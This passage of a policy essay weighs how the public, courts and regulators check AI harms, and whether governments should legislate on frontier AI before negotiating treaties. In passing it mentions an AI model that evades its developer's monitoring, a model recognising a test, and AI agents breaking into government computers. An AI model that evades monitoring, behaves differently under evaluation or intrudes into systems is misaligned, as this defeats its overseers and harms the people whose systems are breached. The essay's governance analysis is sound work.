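Some of the challenges led to payments to individuals, changes to a system or new laws, while others achieved almost nothing. Pi and colleagues link success to five conditions. Challengers did better when they could show a concrete harm and who had caused it, when they formed visible coalitions, and when the organisation had a cheap alternative. They also needed an authority able to enforce the result, and often had to present individual complaints as part of a wider pattern. Strength on one condition did not make up for weakness on another.

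The British exam case shows how quickly a challenge can succeed when all these conditions are met. In 2020 students could see their grades, knew that the government had approved the algorithm, and could point to their teachers' assessments as a substitute. The government gave way within days. In two other disputes, the evidence of wrongdoing was strong but the outcomes differed. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy its files of pirated books, because authors could sue under American copyright law in a court that could make it pay. Clearview AI has largely avoided paying fines from several European authorities because it has no office or assets there.

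Winning a case also does not ensure that the remedy is carried out. When Idaho refused to reveal its benefits formula, claimants argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to challenge the cuts. A 2017 settlement required a new formula, but the state had still not fully carried out its terms by 2026, about fourteen years after the dispute began.

In most of these cases, people challenged a grade, a benefit cut or a wrongful arrest that had already happened, whereas the worst harms from frontier models have not happened yet. The closest case to frontier AI is a 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It had famous supporters and worldwide publicity, but no laboratory announced a pause. Pi and colleagues explain that the harm was still a prediction and that the demand threatened the industry's commercial plans.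 They suggest that campaigners in this position may achieve more by first collecting evidence and securing procedural rights.

The Medicare breach falls somewhere between the exam algorithm and the letter. It had a known victim and a known cause, and better monitoring was a plausible remedy, but hardly anyone suffered a loss worth suing over. Damages are also a poor response to a catastrophe, which might harm people faster than a court could act or cost more than the developer could pay.

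Complaints reveal few violations when people do not know they have grounds to complain. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. State auditors reported in 2025 that the city had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, but the state auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. Rejected applicants rarely know that software made the decision, or whether it was audited. Oversight that relies on complaints, which McCubbins and Schwartz called "fire-alarm" oversight in their work on Congress, works only if someone can detect the harm, so inspectors have to look for hidden harms themselves.

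### After the headlines

Critics of relying on the public say that people lose interest quickly, know little about AI and react to harms they can see. The Medicare case largely supports this. Albanese called the breach minor, according to HeadTopics, but it dominated the news because Medicare is what The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* calls a "prized and trusted institution". A model that had learned to evade its developer's monitoring might be far more dangerous and get no coverage. General unease also achieves little by itself. An August survey had found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, but the government promised a safety regulator only after the breach.

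Still, public attention does not have to last if people use it to create a lasting regulator. With a secure budget and its own engineers, a regulator can keep checking companies after reporters have moved on. Some governments help secure that budget by charging the industry. Britain's financial regulator, for example, is funded by fees from the firms it supervises, so ministers can't cut its funding as easily through the annual budget. It must still avoid becoming too close to those firms.

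A right to sue can also remain useful after public attention fades. In Germany, campaigners spent about five years challenging police data-analysis software in the state of Hesse, until the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the law authorising its use in 2023. Most voters had probably never heard of the software. A frontier AI law could similarly let qualified organisations sue a developer that skipped a required test, before anyone is hurt. Competitors might abuse this right to slow each other down. Legislators could limit the risk by letting these organisations ask only for an order to run the test, not for money.

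When the law requires publication, disclosure depends less on someone asking at the right time. The Australian government published its review's recommendations but not its findings. Services Australia, which had overlooked OpenAI's email, was one of the agencies that carried out the review. Australians learned the details of the official delays because a senator asked for the messages. If the law had required the government to publish a full account within, say, six months, with only security details removed, those details would have become public without a request.

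A later government can weaken these institutions by cutting a budget, narrowing a right to sue or appointing a regulator who prefers not to investigate. The institutions also depend on details that few voters follow. Australia has not yet settled what penalties its new regulator could impose or how quickly companies would have to report an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome a reporting law, and both have good reason to take part in the debate over its terms. When Parliament considers the bill in 2027, organisations with staff who can read it closely and propose amendments may influence it more than the news coverage of September 2026.

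## Should governments legislate first or negotiate first?

Australia plans to introduce its AI law in 2027 without waiting for an international agreement. Whether other governments should do the same depends mostly on which danger they want to prevent. A national law can deal with most of the harm a chatbot does to local users, but it cannot stop a foreign government from building superintelligence. For dangers in between, such as AI agents that break into computers abroad, governments could legislate now and add fairly simple agreements later.

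### Four positions

Andrea Miotti of ControlAI puts a treaty first. He argues in Persuasion that only an international ban can prevent superintelligence, because even if one scientist found a way to control it, another company or country could still rush ahead without controlling it. He also thinks time is short, because training advanced AI now takes scarce chips and data centres that satellites can see, but better algorithms and smaller chips may make training impossible to monitor within a few years. A treaty agreed after that might be useless, whereas a legislature can tighten a weak national law later.

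But Miotti also wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home without waiting for other countries. He points out that people once thought nuclear non-proliferation was unrealistic, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. However, nine countries have nuclear arsenals, and if superintelligence is as dangerous as he believes, a ban would have to stop every country from building it.

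Others would start with national law. After Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in November that humanity could lose control of superintelligence, Representative Yassamin Ansari wrote that the pause and the ban she wants from Congress "can't wait until 2027", VOA reports. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect this order but do not argue for it. They think much AI regulation will be domestic and treaties on many AI issues will be impossible in the short and medium term. They still consider international rules essential and expect them to come from many overlapping institutions.

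The best argument for legislating first is that a national law can bind developers now and create the agencies that a treaty would later need. It can also give companies a reason to want the same rules abroad, as the American ban on CFC spray cans did before the Montreal Protocol. However, some of a regulator's experience would not carry over to a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a domestic regulator and a treaty inspectorate need different things from monitoring tools in chips. An American regulator can order an American company to open its records, but a treaty inspectorate would need evidence that China would also accept.

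A third group would combine national and international rules. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an Indian Express opinion article by an Indian defence and technology adviser, proposes binding national law wherever frontier laboratories operate. Governments would also agree on capability thresholds that trigger tests before release, require cross-border incident reports, and set up a scientific panel. Only the most capable systems would face strict international verification.

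The layered approach would let governments act without first settling their hardest disagreements, and it would not require inspections of every chatbot. But strict verification needs both the United States and China, so it would probably come last, even if the race between them is the greatest danger.

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, oppose binding agreements altogether. They argue that authoritarian governments would ignore a treaty while the United States obeyed it, letting rivals catch up or take the lead. Checking compliance would require deep access to models, data and code, which they think governments and companies would refuse. They also doubt that countries could agree on what "safe" means, since people within a single country disagree. Nuclear treaties had a clearer aim and dealt with materials that were scarce or hard to move.

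The objection about access is strong, as Coe and Vaynman's work on inspections suggests. The other objections depend on what a treaty requires. Governments don't need to share values to agree that a model should not help a novice make nerve gas, or that they should warn each other when an AI agent breaks into a government computer. Neither rule would help a rival catch up much, whereas a cap on training would if only one side obeyed it.

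McBride and Thierer also go too far when they claim that AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". The Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons ban, but it also destroyed missiles in front of American inspectors. In January 2025 they wrote that AI was unlikely to create new weapons threats, but later that year several developers added safeguards against helping novices make biological weapons. McBride and Thierer do say that dialogue between countries on AI safety is wise.

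### A treaty that waits for a trigger

The conditional AI safety treaty would have states agree to a pause before any of them needed to make one. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed it in TIME in November 2024. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would promise to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came "too close to loss of control". Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, turned the idea into a list of provisions:

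1. Government AI safety institutes set a compute threshold and revise it as training methods improve.
2. A developer that trains a model above the threshold lets public testers examine it during training, including its inner workings.
3. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security and risk management.
4. If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, the developer's government makes it pause.

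Ideally, the rules would cover both military and civilian models. The main attraction is that a government could sign before it knew whether a pause would hurt its own companies or a rival's. The government would also give up little at first.

The safety institutes would decide when the risk was too high. But Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the others would have to accept its results. American officials would then judge American models and Chinese officials would judge Chinese ones, and each side would know that finding a danger could make its country fall behind. The proposal includes no procedure for settling disagreements between institutes. The institutes are independent of the companies but not of their governments. In 2025 the Trump administration removed the word "safety" from the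 American institute's name.

The institutes would also have to make decisions based on weak evidence. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model might answer biology questions well but be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Even a failed test is weaker evidence of safety if the model recognised it as a test.

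Much therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. The *TIME* article would let developers build more general systems if they could show that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, or 1 in 50,000. No current test can measure a risk that small, so a strict regulator would have to refuse every model the rule covered. The 2025 version is ambiguous about the burden of proof. It calls on developers to convince the institutes that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but requires a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. An institute that could not tell whether the risk was unacceptable could justify either requiring a pause or allowing the model, and with today's tests this would happen often.

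Negotiators would also need to decide which training would stop. In the *TIME* version, signatories would halt all potentially unsafe training within their borders. In the later paper, the pause seems to apply only to the model that failed. A rival with a slightly weaker model could then keep training and catch up, so the leading country would have a reason to hide the danger.

Finke warns that companies with money at stake would try to meet the conditions for ending an AI treaty whether or not the danger had passed. They would have the same reason to stay just below a trigger. An institute would also face borderline cases, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which was a loss of control in one sense but far from the permanent loss the treaty is meant to prevent.

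### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, assume that the leading AI countries already have regulators. A new International AI Organization would check whether each country's rules met a minimum standard and whether its regulator enforced them. Members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

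One possible standard would require licences for models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed developers. Countries would also make developers liable for harm.

The trade rules are meant to make joining worthwhile. Suppose safety rules would cost a country's AI companies $5 billion a year, and those companies earn $3 billion a year in member countries. Their government would do better to stay out. If more countries joined, and the companies had $8 billion a year at stake, the government would do better to adopt the rules. Trager and colleagues think a few large economies could start the system, and that it would not need a treaty.

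Members would have to write the trade bans into their own laws to be certified. Governments often fail to punish violators because each hopes another will bear the cost, but under this rule a government would have to change its law to avoid imposing the penalty. Still, if a country with a large market left the agreement, other members might drop their bans too. Trager and colleagues support their choice of trade penalties with Hoffman's study of treaties, but that study has little evidence on enforcement outside trade and finance.

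The new organisation would decide whether a country met the standard. Trager and colleagues suggest a board like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which reserves seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, as judged by the outgoing board. A similar rule would give seats to the United States and China now, and to other countries if they caught up. Technical experts, civil society groups and countries without frontier developers would also have a say.

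Each country would inspect its own companies, so American officials would not need to enter Chinese laboratories, or Chinese officials to enter American ones. Small countries could ask the organisation to do their inspections. This addresses much of McBride and Thierer's concern about access, but not all of it, because setting a good compute threshold may require knowing how efficient the best secret training methods are. A government could recommend a threshold without explaining it, but others might not trust the recommendation.

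International aviation works in a similar way. For example, China's aviation law recognises foreign aircraft certificates that meet the UN aviation organisation's minimum standards. But AI models are harder to stop at a border than planes, because they can be sent as files and don't have to land at an airport that can turn them away. Customs officers also can't tell which model helped to design an imported car.

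Certification would work badly without the United States, which would not qualify today because Congress has not created a regulator that could license frontier models. Members would have to either ban American AI products that many of their own companies use or, more likely, lower the standard. The system therefore depends on national law coming first in the United States, where it matters most.

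Trager and colleagues also leave out military and intelligence systems, which they expect to be harder to regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that national AI laws also frequently exempt defence and national security, and that governments often publish no rules for those fields, so outsiders cannot tell whether any exist.

### Four cases

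| Case | What national law can do alone | What a treaty adds | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot harms local users | Order changes, fine the company, compensate victims or block the service | Help with evidence and with collecting fines abroad | Harm that nobody traces to the chatbot; users who get around a block |
| An agent breaks into a foreign government's system | Make developers monitor their agents and report incidents; make agencies secure their networks | A duty to warn the other government quickly, keep records and help investigate | Break-ins that nobody notices; agents that spies use on purpose |
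| A developer releases a dangerous model for download | Require tests and forbid the release at home | The same ban in every member country, with trade penalties for countries that allow such releases | Copies people already have; stolen models; developers in countries outside the treaty |
| Two states race to superintelligence | Slow the country's own developers and show the rival that it has done so | Limits on both sides, inspections and penalties | Secret projects; small hidden data centres; a state that leaves the treaty |

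Governments have little reason to wait for a treaty before regulating chatbots that harm local users. They disagree about what a chatbot may say, and separate national laws let them learn which rules work.

Handling a break-in like the one at Medicare needs both national law and a treaty, but the treaty could be short. National law could require the AI developer to tell its own government within three days, and the treaty could require that government to warn the victim's government within another day. The US-China incident channel could carry such warnings, but only if companies had reported the incidents to their governments.

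For downloadable models, one country outside the treaty could undo the ban everywhere else. Certification would pressure that country's government, but a group that gives its model away has no export earnings to lose. According to the Indian Express article, Chinese open-weight models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, so rules that covered only Western developers would miss many users.

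National law can do least about a race between states. One state's restrictions can reassure a rival that already fears winning, but a rival that wants to win may take the lead. In theory, a conditional treaty suits this case better, because both states could sign before the pause required either to give up much. But once the pause was triggered, each would still have to believe the other's test results.

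### When fear of rivals stalls a law

Legislators have passed AI safety laws despite foreign competition, but most of these laws, such as those in California and New York, cost developers little. No country with a leading developer is known to have capped or paused frontier training by law. Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto. After Labour took office, *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay aligned with the Trump administration, and Britain still has no such law.

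The same fear can stop a treaty. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that did not also set commitments for developing countries, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. An AI treaty that bound China might overcome this objection, but only if senators believed China would comply.

Legislators could instead make the strictest parts of a national law conditional, requiring tests and incident reports at once but limiting training only after officials confirmed that rival countries named in the law had adopted similar limits. The EU took a similar approach to climate change. It promised to cut its emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable commitments, but it never adopted the higher target. A conditional law keeps a country from limiting training alone, but the limits may never take effect.

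Legislating first can also make later talks harder. The EU and California already use different compute thresholds, and by the time negotiators try to agree on a common one, companies and regulators on each side will have built their procedures around their own threshold.

### When talks become a reason to wait

UN talks on cyberspace show how slow negotiations can be. According to the Indian Express article, a group of government experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms, such as not attacking critical infrastructure. A later round ended in deadlock in 2017. The General Assembly then created two rival sets of talks, which reaffirmed the same 11 norms in 2021. Countries still passed many national cybersecurity laws in those years, so the talks did not stop legislation.

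Aviation emissions are a clearer example of international talks delaying a law. From 2012 the EU required airlines to hold permits for emissions from all flights to and from its airports. China, India and the United States objected. That November the EU proposed suspending the rule for flights to and from countries outside Europe, to give the UN's aviation organisation time to agree on a global scheme. The organisation adopted one in 2016, based on buying offsets, but the EU has repeatedly extended the exemption. The EU's law probably helped push other countries into negotiating, but the negotiations then kept it from applying to most long flights.

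More than 130 governments made a similar trade in 2021. They agreed not to introduce new taxes on digital companies until the end of 2023 while they negotiated a tax treaty, then missed their target of signing it by mid-2024. Governments negotiating on AI could reduce this risk by remaining free to pass their own laws during the talks and by agreeing that the treaty would set only minimum rules.

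No government is publicly known to be delaying a frontier AI law because of treaty talks. In the United States, the greater risk is that there will be neither a law nor a treaty, since Trump rejects global rules and prefers to let AI companies police themselves at home.

A country that passes a law without waiting for a treaty will have tests, incident reports and inspectors even if the treaty never comes. Supporters of a treaty can reply that these measures will not matter if someone builds superintelligence that nobody can control. That is a good reason to start negotiating now, but not to postpone testing and reporting laws. Such laws would do little to slow a country's developers and would give its negotiators better information.
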